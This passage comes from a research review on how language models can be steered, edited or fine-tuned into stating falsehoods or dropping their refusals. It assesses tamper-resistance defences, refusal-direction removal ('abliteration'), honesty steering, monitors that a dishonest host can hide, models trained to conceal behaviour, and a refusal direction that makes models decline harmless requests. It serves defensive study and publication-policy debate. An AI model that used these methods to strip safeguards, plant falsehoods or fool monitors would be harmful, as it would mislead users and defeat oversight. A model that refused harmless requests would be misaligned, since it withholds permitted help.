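An honest host can run all of these detection methods because it controls the model and can read every activation. They are therefore most useful against an intruder, or against images and other inputs designed to steer the model. The host should run the monitor separately from the serving software, because an intruder who can change the activations may also be able to change the monitor.

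A developer who downloads a model can use the same tools, but has to measure the normal range on the official copy. If the downloaded file already has a steering vector stored in its bias terms, a range measured on that file will include the vector's effect, and the steered activations will look normal.

Customers of a hosted service don't see its activations. They can run the service's answers through their own copy of the model and apply a deception probe to that copy, as *AgentDecept* did with Gemini's transcripts, but this examines only the text, so it can't reveal a vector added on the host's machine. They can also ask the hosted model whether someone is steering it. But a dishonest host can rewrite the reply, switch off the monitors or hide their alarms, unless hardware attestation covers the monitoring code and the way its results reach the customer.

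## Training models to resist tampering

A model can report that someone is steering it and still give the false answer, so detection alone does not protect users. Developers have therefore tried to train tamper-resistant models, which are meant to keep their intended behaviour when someone changes their weights or activations. Almost all of this work aims to keep models refusing harmful requests, and there appears to be no published test of whether such training also keeps them truthful.

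### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as training to refuse harmful requests, and then repeats these steps:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on harmful text, as an attacker would.
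2. Measure how unsafe the copy has become.
3. Adjust the original model so that the same attack would do less damage, while keeping its predictions and activations on harmless text close to what they were.

In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[L_safety(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

where E is the average over the simulated attacks, L_safety is high when the attacked copy is unsafe, and L_retain is high when the model has lost ordinary ability. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two. The second term is essential, because a developer could make a safeguard impossible to remove by overwriting the whole model with noise.

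The choice of L_safety strongly affected the results. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to keep attackers from recovering dangerous knowledge by maximizing the attacker's training error, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack and then fell again. Rewarding entropy, so that the attacked copy spread its probability evenly over many tokens, worked better, and the simulated attacker made little progress at any stage.

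In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks and reported resistance to hundreds of steps (weight updates). They did not aim to stop other kinds of attack. Later tests have been much less favourable.

A newer method, PATCHER, simulates longer attacks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) argues that earlier defences fail partly because their simulated attacks are much shorter than real ones. Long simulations are expensive, so PATCHER runs one, records the total change δ that it makes to the weights, and reuses δ for many training updates. Each update lowers

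a · L(θ + δ) + (1 − a) · L(θ)

where L measures how poorly the model predicts safe answers and a is a number between 0 and 1. The first term trains the attacked model to stay safe, and the second does the same for the unattacked one.

After hostile fine-tuning on one dataset, a small model protected by PATCHER complied with 18%, 18% and 27% of harmful requests on three benchmarks. The next-best method was plain fine-tuning with no special protection, at 56%, 39% and 59%. The three older defences in the comparison did worse than that, and TAR did worst, at 80% to 94%. With a different attack dataset, PATCHER's advantage on the first benchmark shrank to 71% against 76%. PATCHER's developers ran these tests themselves, mainly on a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

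### Disrupting harmful internal states

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that changes what happens inside a model when it starts to write something harmful. Many different attacks can lead to the same harmful answer, so the method targets the activations that produce that answer, whichever attack is used.

The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. On harmful texts, training lowers

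max(0, cos(h_original, h_new))

where h_original and h_new are the two models' activations and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The penalty is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, at which point the new model's later layers no longer receive the signal that used to produce the harmful text. On harmless texts, training instead lowers the distance between h_original and h_new, which keeps ordinary behaviour intact. A successful circuit breaker makes the model refuse or write nonsense.

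In the first results, an attack on the activations of Llama-3-8B succeeded 91.2% of the time before the training and 8.7% afterwards, and the model's score for conversation barely changed. The success rate of another attack, which alters the vectors that represent the input tokens, fell from 80.4% to 9.6%. Within weeks, Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to that second kind of attack and reached a 100% success rate against circuit-breaker models.

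### Training under altered activations

Latent adversarial training, or LAT, is the approach closest to a defence against steering, because it trains the model while something is changing its activations. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes two alternating steps. The first finds the small change δ to the activations f(x) that does most to spoil the model's answer to x. The second trains the model to give the right answer y anyway. The objective is to minimise

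max L(f(x) + δ, y), over all δ no longer than ε

where L is the error and ε limits the size of the change. A model that passed this test perfectly would resist every steering vector up to length ε at the place where δ was applied. In practice, training covers a limited set of texts and finds only approximately the worst δ. An attacker can also exceed ε.

In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler version that trains with random changes instead of the worst ones. They showed that random changes to the activations could make safety-trained models comply with harmful requests. They then trained six models, all from 2024, to keep their original answers under such changes, and blended each trained model with its original to preserve ability. The attack's average success rate fell in all six, from 57% to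 22% in the best case and from 35% to 28% in the worst. Accuracy on two reasoning benchmarks fell by at most five percentage points. However, the test also used random changes, while an attacker would choose a direction, which the study found usually worked better.

ReFAT, short for refusal feature adversarial training, prepares a model for one particular change. Refusals depend largely on a single direction r in the activations, and an attacker can suppress them by removing that direction. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024), the researchers removed it themselves during training, replacing h with

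h − (h·r)r

where r has length one, and trained the model to refuse harmful requests even so. Because training changes the model, they kept recomputing r. The model then has to learn to refuse by some other route.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can remove dangerous material before training, instead of protecting a safeguard, so that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to teach the model the missing knowledge, which takes more work than removing its tendency to refuse.

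Casper and colleagues report that filtering an entire scientific field out of the training data can produce more durable safeguards. In several studies, this greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, and some filtered models resisted thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. One filtering system used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, although it discarded many harmless documents. Results vary, and a filter applied to OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective.

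Filtering has not produced durable safeguards for narrow scientific topics or for simple propensities, such as toxicity or refusal. A filtered model can also use dangerous information in its prompt, so a search tool can restore much of what the filter removed. Even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, although an attacker still has to find suitable training data.

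### TamperBench

Developers test their defences with different attacks and measures, so their results are hard to compare. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine attacks. Two of the attacks fine-tuned the model on harmless data, to represent accidental damage. Six fine-tuned it on harmful data, and one altered its internal representations while it ran.

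An attack can fail because its settings were poorly chosen, which makes a weak defence look strong. For each combination of model and attack, the researchers ran an automated search of 40 trials and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, by no more than 10% in relative terms. A model that scored 45% before the attack had to keep at least 40.5%. Without this limit, the search could choose a model that complied with every request but had lost most of its knowledge. In one such case, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 59% to 18%.

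The researchers measured harm with StrongREJECT, which rates answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the answer is. For every model, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74 within the limit. The models included five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that their developers had protected with TAR, circuit breakers, LAT, ReFAT and CRL, a variant of circuit breakers.

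TAR lowered the highest score under attack the most, by 0.12 compared with the undefended model, but it severely reduced the model's ability. Before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that drop came from not following the answer format, and the rest came from wrong answers. CRL preserved the model's ability and reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning, but its highest score under attack was 0.87, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.88.

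Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to each of three models. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9% without making those models safe. Four others left average harm under hostile attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the three models. TAR lowered that average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

The defences did better against weaker attacks. When the researchers limited an attack to 64 steps with 2% harmful data and tuned the defences against it, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, the score was still at least 0.82 with every tuned defence.

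Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but larger models were not obviously more resistant. In smaller trials, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B reached 0.93.

The University of Waterloo's statement about the study, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, warns that people could use such models for mass disinformation campaigns. In that scenario, the model produces false text because the person running it asked for it. TamperBench did not test whether tampering makes a model deceive someone who asks it an honest question.

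### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

Casper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a wider review. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps or examples of hostile fine-tuning, but in outside tests the best post-training defences have withstood only several hundred steps. When a method withstands more, the model usually loses much of its knowledge or fluency.

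Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and another defence, SEAM. SEAM is designed to arrange the weights so that training the model to give better harmful answers makes it worse at everything else. The researchers got round both defences without fine-tuning, by editing the refusal direction out of the weights. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B complied with harmful requests on three benchmarks before and after this edit.

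| Defence | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 13%, 85% | 5%, 97% | 7%, 97% |
| SEAM | 2%, 73% | 0%, 96% | 1%, 93% |
| TAR | 5%, 26% | 4%, 62% | 29%, 33% |

SEAM's defense was never triggered, because it works only when someone trains the model. TAR held up better, but it is unclear by how much, because Kuo and colleagues give different figures for TAR after the edit elsewhere in the same paper (68% on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench), apparently for the same test. All these rates count a request as successful if any of many versions of the edit worked, so a single edited model would comply less often. Adding the edit to the training, much as ReFAT does, reduced the attacks' success by only 10% to 20%.

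Training a behaviour in from the start may not help either. *Steerable by Design* (November 2026) describes models that learn during pretraining to respond to a developer's controls. An attacker who could subtract a concept's direction from the activations weakened these controls about as much as ones the developer had added later.

### From refusal to truthfulness

In principle, TAR and LAT could protect true answers the way they protect refusals. A developer could simulate an attack that makes the model call Sydney the capital of Australia, then train the attacked model to say Canberra. But training on ten thousand facts might not protect others, because each factual question has its own right answer, whereas a refusal is much the same for every harmful request.

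Some evidence suggests that LAT can generalise from a small set of examples. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) applied it to 66 statements about personality traits, without any harmful requests, and reports that this made models less harmful. Earlier versions used at least 500 harmful examples and 150,000 harmless ones. A developer could try the same with statements about honesty. But if steering changes what the model represents as true, even an honest model could state a falsehood.

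Circuit breakers would have to target internal states that occur when a model deceives someone but not when it does legitimate work. Models have to represent falsehoods to write fiction, explain misconceptions or find mistakes in an essay, so disrupting every state that represents a falsehood would damage these abilities. Disrupting only sincere assertions of falsehoods would be better, but if steering makes the model represent a false statement as true, the circuit breaker might have nothing to detect.

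ReFAT relies on refusal having one main direction. Ying and colleagues found both general and subject-specific directions for truth, so a developer would have to defend many. An attacker can also make a steering vector as large as they like, whereas removing a direction takes away only what is already there.

Filtering is the least promising of these approaches. Explaining how to make a weapon takes dangerous knowledge, but a model can say that Sydney is the capital of Australia without any special knowledge. A model that knows the capital is Canberra can also deny it. Removing the true fact from the training data would make the model more likely to guess wrong, and removing false claims would help little because the model could still combine ordinary words into new ones. Filtering has also failed to protect simple propensities, and a tendency to tell the truth looks more like one of those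 than like a field of knowledge.

TamperBench's method would also need to change to test attacks on truthfulness. It excludes attacks that lower a model's MMLU-Pro score too much. This works for refusal because a model can comply with harmful requests and still score well. But an attack that made the model answer wrongly on every subject would lower the score, so the benchmark would exclude it. The benchmark would have to measure the planted falsehoods separately from the questions that the attacker wants the model to keep answering correctly.

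The same overlap affects the defences. Even before any attack, the TAR model gave enough wrong answers to lower its MMLU-Pro score by about 19 points, so the defence would be little help to a developer who wants fewer falsehoods.

### Defences against planted facts

The nearest existing work on hostile knowledge edits repairs the model after the attack. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used only the altered weights to identify the answer an edit had planted, with up to 99% accuracy. They also reversed up to 94% of edits without any information about what the attacker had changed. Reversing edits could help a developer who has downloaded a suspicious file, though replacing the file would be simpler if an official copy were available.

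Youssef and colleagues describe a defence against false facts placed in the prompt. It trains special tokens to restore the model's original answer, but it works for only one kind of edit and requires changing the model.

Models already have some natural resistance to large numbers of edits. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) found that models kept their general ability through only a few dozen edits with the methods of the time, though larger models and those trained to follow instructions lost less of it. An attacker who planted hundreds of falsehoods would therefore probably have damaged the model noticeably. Newer methods, such as *DynEdit*, are designed to remove this limit.

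A model that resisted every change to its facts would also cause problems for honest users. Governments change and scientists correct mistakes, and people edit models to keep them current. Some researchers even want models to learn certain falsehoods. Casper and colleagues describe proposals to teach models wrong instructions for hazardous procedures, so that anyone who gets past the refusals receives useless advice. It is hard to train a model to resist only hostile changes, since they often use the same technique as legitimate ones.

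### What training cannot stop

No training can prevent a host from changing a model's answers, because the host can change the final token scores in the running code. If a model is asked for Australia's capital and Canberra leads Sydney by m in log-odds, adding more than m to Sydney's score makes Sydney the more likely answer. Training can increase m, but the host can always add more because m is finite.

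Tamper resistance could still help against redistributors and intruders, who have less control than a host. A defence could succeed against them by making the tampered model visibly worse.

TAR's entropy objective and SEAM both aim to make a tampered model fail visibly, so that users would see conflicting answers or incoherent text. An attacker can respond by testing many settings in private and releasing only a version that looks normal. TamperBench imitates this process with a search, which found a damaging version of every model, but that result concerns refusals rather than truthfulness.

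### Why truth might be easier to protect

The failures so far may be weak evidence about truthfulness, because refusal is a superficial behavior that developers add late in training. Gu and colleagues describe current safety training as shallow because it changes a model's outputs but leaves much of its internal representation alone. A well-known fact, by contrast, appears many times in the pretraining data and is connected to many other facts. Casper and colleagues note that once a model has absorbed knowledge, it is hard to remove or substantially change. The attack studies are consistent with this. Wang and Shu's steering lowered truthfulness much less than it lowered refusals, and edited models often returned to the true answer when someone rephrased the question.

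Large models can sometimes recover from steering without special training. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards topics unrelated to the question. In 3.8% of trials, Llama-3.3-70B interrupted itself with a remark such as "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then gave a better answer while the steering was still on. Telling it to watch for going off topic raised this to 14.8%. Without that instruction, four smaller models recovered less than 1% of the time. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on examples of self-correction made it try to correct itself more often, but not more successfully.

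These rates are low, and a false answer about Australia's capital is harder to notice than a sudden change of subject. McKenzie and colleagues also warn that such resistance could block helpful steering, since the model can't distinguish it from harmful steering. Even so, the result shows that a model's later computation can partly overcome a steering vector that is still active.

A defence against steering would also have an advantage that a defence against fine-tuning lacks, because strong steering makes text incoherent. In the earlier Canberra example, steering that shifted the log-odds by 4.4 worked about 86% of the time. Suppose training raises Canberra's log-odds lead from 2.2 to 5. At the same steering strength, with 95% of replies still coherent, Sydney's probability is only 35% and the attack works 34% of the time. Doubling the strength raises Sydney's probability to 98%, but if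 only 45% of replies are coherent, the attack works 44% of the time. An intermediate strength might do better, but the defence would still make a convincing attack much harder, though not impossible.

This argument fails if the training also makes the model more fluent under steering. If 95% of replies stayed coherent at double the strength, the attack would work 93% of the time, more often than before the defence. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's models, which were trained to detect steering, stayed fluent and gave the attacker's chosen answer more often. LAT should help more, because it trains a model to answer correctly despite steering rather than to report it, but on facts outside the training set it might only make the model more fluent. A developer would have to measure both accuracy and fluency under steering on facts that the training didn't cover. Even a successful defence against steering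 would leave a model open to fine-tuning, which avoids incoherence and, as Slocum and colleagues showed, can plant falsehoods that the model defends when challenged.

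## Whether interpretability research raises or lowers the risk

Steering vectors come from interpretability research, which studies what a model's internal computations represent and how they produce its behaviour. This research has also produced truth probes, activation monitors and some of the training methods that developers hope will make models resist tampering. The same published work can therefore help both people who want a model to state falsehoods and people who want to stop them.

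### Measuring net risk

An attacker who has never heard of steering can still write a hidden system prompt or fine-tune the model. It would be misleading to blame the research for everything an attacker does with it, since some of the harm would have happened anyway. The same goes for defenders, who had other tools before. Net risk here means

net risk = (harm attackers do with the research − harm they would do with their next best method) − (harm defenders prevent with the research − harm they would prevent without it)

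Suppose a dishonest host could mislead 1,000 users with a hidden prompt before anyone noticed, and 1,300 by steering. The attacker's gain is the 300 additional users. If new detection tools protect 700 users elsewhere and older tools would have protected 200, the defenders' gain is 500. Net risk is 300 − 500 = −200, so the research has prevented more harm than it caused. Nobody has measured these quantities for confident falsehoods, but the example shows that both gains should be measured against what older methods could already do.

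Attackers who find steering disappointing can go back to prompts, so the research wastes at most some of their effort. Defenders can end up worse off, for example if a host trusts a faulty monitor and stops making other checks. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list this kind of false confidence among the risks of interpretability, along with malicious exploitation, failure in deployment and misallocated resources.

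An expert who can't steer a model will fine-tune it instead, but a novice may have no alternative. In that case, an easy steering tool lets the novice carry out an attack that would otherwise be beyond them.

Researchers can use evidence to answer three narrower questions: whether the attack depends on interpretability research, whether it takes fewer resources or is harder to detect than other ways of making a model state falsehoods, and whether defensive tools still work when the attacker runs the model.

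Whether an attack needs interpretability research depends partly on what counts as interpretability. Barez and colleagues include knowledge editing among the field's applications to safety. If editing counts, the attacker's next best methods are prompting and fine-tuning, which need no knowledge of a model's internals. Counting editing makes little difference to the comparison, because fine-tuning has planted falsehoods more firmly than editing has.

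### How the refusal direction became a tool

No steering attack on truthfulness is known outside research, so the best evidence of how people misuse interpretability findings comes from their use to remove models' refusals.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) found, in each of 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, a direction in the activations that controlled refusal. Removing this direction made the models comply with harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a request to list the health benefits of yoga, where one model's reply described the information as potentially dangerous.

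The researchers also made the removal permanent by editing the weights. Without a system prompt, six edited models complied with 61% to 80% of the harmful requests in a standard benchmark. Llama 2's default system prompt cut the 70-billion-parameter version's compliance from 63% to 4%, but anyone who controls a model can leave the prompt out.

Those models are long out of date, but the method still works. Glass and colleagues used a version of it on a 2025 model, and a July 2026 article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center reports that others have done the same to Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters.

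People could already remove refusals by fine-tuning. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) cites a team that did this to a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200. Arditi and colleagues' method cost less than $5 for a model of that size and needed no examples of harmful answers. They acknowledged that it "marginally lowers the bar", but did not think it substantially changed the risk of releasing open-weight models.

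The method then spread under the name "abliteration". Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, says Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. They outnumbered models whose safeguards people had removed in other ways. A packaged tool that became more popular from February 2026 automates the process and can finish in a few minutes.

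*Uncensored AI in the Wild* gives an earlier count that covers every method of removing safeguards. By 9 September 2025, it had found 8,608 modified models on Hugging Face, with 43.1 million downloads in total. Both figures probably overstate the number of distinct models and users, because the search relied on keywords such as "roleplay", many entries repackage the same model, and one person may download a file several times. The modified models were also less than half a percent of everything on the site. But on 50 unsafe prompts, 20 of them complied 80.0% of the time on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models.

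Many of these models would probably have appeared without the research. According to the same study, uncensored models were already multiplying in mid-2023, about a year before Arditi and colleagues published their paper. The study links later jumps in their number to the release of new models for people to modify. Growth was fastest in the second half of 2024, soon after the paper, but the new method, the new models or both could have caused it.

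Still, the popularity of abliteration suggests that the finding made refusals easier to remove. The prediction that it would matter only marginally looks right for people who could already fine-tune a model, but the effect on everyone else looks larger, because packaged tools let them use the method with much less skill.

Some of the resulting models do harm. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports that cybercriminals increasingly build malicious services on uncensored models. Such models can also write disinformation on request, as the Russian influence network's altered Llama 3 probably did.

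Removing refusals also seems to make models slightly less truthful. Arditi and colleagues found that accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points in the largest model from each of five families, while scores on general knowledge changed less. They suggest accuracy fell because many of the questions concern misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

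The method became popular even though the theory behind it was incomplete. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examines 11 categories of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each, and that removing a direction leaves some components of refusal in place. This suggests that attackers have a general advantage, because they need only one direction that works well enough, while a defender has to find every direction that could disrupt the behaviour they want to protect.

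### Steering models towards honesty

Steering can also make models more honest. Góral and colleagues tested this on seven open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They spread the steering across a model's layers instead of applying it to a single layer, and measured the effect with the MASK honesty benchmark.

In six of the seven models, the new method produced higher honesty scores than either no steering or single-layer steering. It raised the score from 27.0 to 33.9 in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 23.4 to 30.1 in Qwen-2.5-14B, whereas single-layer steering lowered the score in both. In the seventh model, Mistral-7B, the score rose from 18.9 to 32.9 with the new method but to 40.7 with single-layer steering.

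In two of the models, the researchers also compared steering against fine-tuning for honesty. Both helped, but steering helped more. This comparison matters most for net risk because it shows what defenders gain by steering instead of using another available method.

All seven models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and even the best scores were far below 100. The researchers tuned their method on a quarter of the benchmark and then reported scores for all of it, which may have inflated the gains slightly.

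Herbster and colleagues, in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), achieved higher scores on a larger model. They found a boundary between the activations of honest and dishonest answers, and steered only the tokens that fell on the dishonest side. If ρ is a token's position along the honesty direction v, m is the boundary and s is a target well inside the honest range, the first method replaces

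h with h + (s − ρ)v when ρ is below m

and otherwise leaves h alone. Suppose the boundary is 1 and the target is 4. A token at −1 moves to 4, while a token at 3 stays where it is. The second method reflects tokens across the boundary, so −1 becomes 3 and a token at 0.9 barely moves, to 1.1. The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Test | Comparison | Moved to target | Reflected |
|---|---|---|---|
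| MASK honesty, normal model | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| MASK honesty, misaligned model | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |
| Games won against lying players | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| Hidden behaviours found in an audit | About 40%, with an earlier steering tool | 80% to 90% | 80% to 90% |

Fine-tuning on risky financial data had made the misaligned model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. The honesty vector came from the original model but still worked on the altered one. A developer might therefore be able to compute a vector on an official copy and use it to test a suspicious download.

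The games were rounds of *Among Us*, in which some players have to lie to win. The researchers steered only the liars, and the other players won far more often.

The audit used *AuditBench* (2026), which gives an AI investigator a model that has learned to conceal some behaviour. The investigator can compare the model's normal answers with steered ones. Without any steering, it found 42% to 44% of the hidden behaviours, so the earlier steering tool hadn't helped. The new methods roughly doubled the discovery rate compared with either no steering or the earlier tool.

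Honesty steering only partly repaired the misaligned model, reducing its share of misaligned answers from 41% to between 21% and 24%, whereas the original model gave none. Moving tokens to the target also made Llama's ordinary answers worse. A judge model chose the steered answers over unsteered ones only about 9% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. Reflection did much less damage, with its answers chosen about 42% of the time. The improvements on MASK and in the games also appeared in Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 model, but the audit and the repair of the misaligned model used only Llama.

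The more serious limit is that honesty steering pushes a model towards answers it represents as true, even if they are false. It might expose a model that represents Canberra as Australia's capital but answers "Sydney". If someone has fine-tuned the model to represent Sydney as the capital, its honest answer will still be "Sydney". Herbster and colleagues did not test planted facts or models that someone was steering towards falsehood.

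Like activation monitors, honesty steering does not protect customers from a dishonest host, who can turn it off or steer the model toward dishonesty.

Defensive tools can themselves be a weak point. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) shows that a corrupted interpretability component can change what an otherwise unaltered model writes.

### Why falsehood differs from refusal

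Thousands of models have had their refusal direction removed, but models steered towards falsehood may not spread as widely, because fewer people would want them. People download uncensored models because they want a model that never refuses, and few would knowingly download one that lies to them. A tool for making models that lie would therefore lack the large community of willing users that helped abliteration spread.

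Attackers can already use hidden prompts and fine-tuning to make models state falsehoods. Steering increases the harm only if it is better than these methods in some way, and in published tests it has been less reliable at producing a chosen falsehood.

One weakness of this argument is that people may adopt an easier method even when they already have another. Fine-tuning could already remove refusals cheaply, yet the research-based method overtook it. A steering tool could hardly be easier to use than a one-sentence prompt, but it could be easier than fine-tuning.

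Steering applied in the running code can also be harder to find than a prompt or a changed weights file. An attacker who expects an inspection may care more about that than about reliability. An intruder who can alter activations but not prompts or weights may have no other method.

The number of shared models is also a poor measure of this threat, because a single altered copy can deceive many people. An attacker may be able to distribute one as an uncensored model, since users of those models already run files that strangers have modified and expect the answers to differ from the original's. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that the top five accounts supplied 60.6% of the downloads, so a falsehood planted in one popular file could reach many users. The study reports no sign that this has happened.

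Most evidence that steering is unreliable comes from older models and simple methods. Newer methods keep text coherent under stronger steering, so attackers could gain more from it.

The table applies the net-risk comparison to each kind of attacker. Its entries are inferred from the studies in this and earlier sections, since nobody has measured both sides of the comparison together.

| Attacker | What the research adds to the attack | What it adds to the defence | Likely net effect |
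|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest host | A way to alter answers without changing the prompt or the weights | Little, because the host controls the activations and the monitors | Slightly higher risk |
| Redistributor of altered files | Little beyond what fine-tuning already offers | Probes, honesty steering and tools that trace edits, all usable on the downloaded copy | Probably lower risk |
| Intruder at an honest host | A way to bias answers with limited access | Activation monitors, if the intruder can't tamper with them | Unclear |

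The entry for hosts is "slightly" because most customers never inspect the prompt or the weights, so a dishonest host usually has little reason to use more than a prompt. The estimate for redistributed files holds only if developers test what they download. If they don't, even good tools won't help defenders there.

### What researchers should publish

Some of the best-known arguments for secrecy in interpretability concern the risk of advancing AI capabilities rather than enabling attacks such as steering. In 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* that understanding models could help companies build more powerful ones. He supported interpretability research but wanted researchers to keep private any insight that might significantly advance capabilities, or share it only within a network of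 people from different organisations who promised not to use it that way. He conceded that secrecy would slow research, and guessed that the field was not yet close to such insights.

One reader replied that this underestimates the downsides of secrecy. Interpretability produces tools as well as insights, and tools improve because thousands of people use, complain about and fix them. A commenter on another post, *should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, agreed that researchers should hold back a result if they strongly suspect it is dangerous, but rejected general caution about the whole field.

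A study of how models represent truth helps people build probes and monitors, but an attacker would still have much of the work to do. Tested instructions for steering a model to produce fluent falsehoods would help attackers far more directly.

Supporters of openness argue that people can't fix weaknesses they don't know about. Arditi and colleagues justified publishing their method partly on the grounds that policymakers and researchers need to agree on how fragile current safeguards are. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, went further and released software that removes safeguards and measures the result. They calculate

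effective dangerous capability = accuracy on dangerous questions × rate of compliance

A model that answers 70% of such questions correctly but complies with only 10% of requests scores 7%. If removing its safeguards raises compliance to 90%, the model scores 63%. In tests on Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the gap between the two scores grew with model size. The researchers hope that a standard set of attacks will lead to better defences, as a standard set did for image classifiers.

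Software that measures how easily a model's safeguards can be removed also removes them, so it could help attackers. By mid-2025 it probably helped them little, because thousands of modified models were already public. This defence would be weaker for a toolkit that steers models towards falsehood, because no comparable supply of such models is known.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the packaged abliteration tool, told NPR that a very small set of companies decides what AI may say, and that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power. This political argument for openness supports letting people choose how their own models behave, but it doesn't justify secretly altering a model that other people rely on, because they haven't chosen the change.

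The article from the Combating Terrorism Center warns about abliteration but supports open-weight models. In its tests, two models with their safeguards removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism. It calls for developers to test how well a model's refusals resist removal before they release it. But it says that "none of this is a case against publishing weights", citing the value of open models for cost, privacy and national control.

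Researchers can take a middle course between full publication and secrecy by publishing their measurements and withholding the tools. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people can manipulate AI search results through online posts, reports its results but withholds the templates for generating content. It argues that manipulators can already buy such services, whereas defenders need the figures to decide what to fix first. *SteerCheck* (2026), which audits the reliability of steering, describes the technique as dual use and releases diagnostic code instead of model weights.

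Delaying the release of a steering vector would achieve much less. A vector belongs to a particular model, and anyone who has the weights and knows the method can usually compute a new one with little compute. Withholding a finished tool is more useful, because attackers must then find their own settings that change the answer without ruining the text, which is often the hard part of steering. For example, the refusal direction method had been public since 2024, but ordinary users found it much easier once someone automated it. The protection is temporary, though, since someone else can write the same tool.

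Delaying publication must also give defenders time to act. In software security, researchers often warn a company privately so that it can issue a fix before they publish, but nobody can send a fix to every copy of an open-weight model. Advance notice could still help honest hosts add a monitor or a developer strengthen its next release.

Sharing results only within a trusted network, as Soares proposed, would keep more information from attackers, but it could exclude small developers and independent testers, who are among the people most likely to run a model that someone else has altered.

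Withholding test results would hurt defenders the most. Nobody has yet published a full test of whether steering can make a model state falsehoods with confidence. If researchers ran one and kept the result private, hosts and developers would not know whether to spend money on monitors, but a capable attacker could download a model and run the same test alone.
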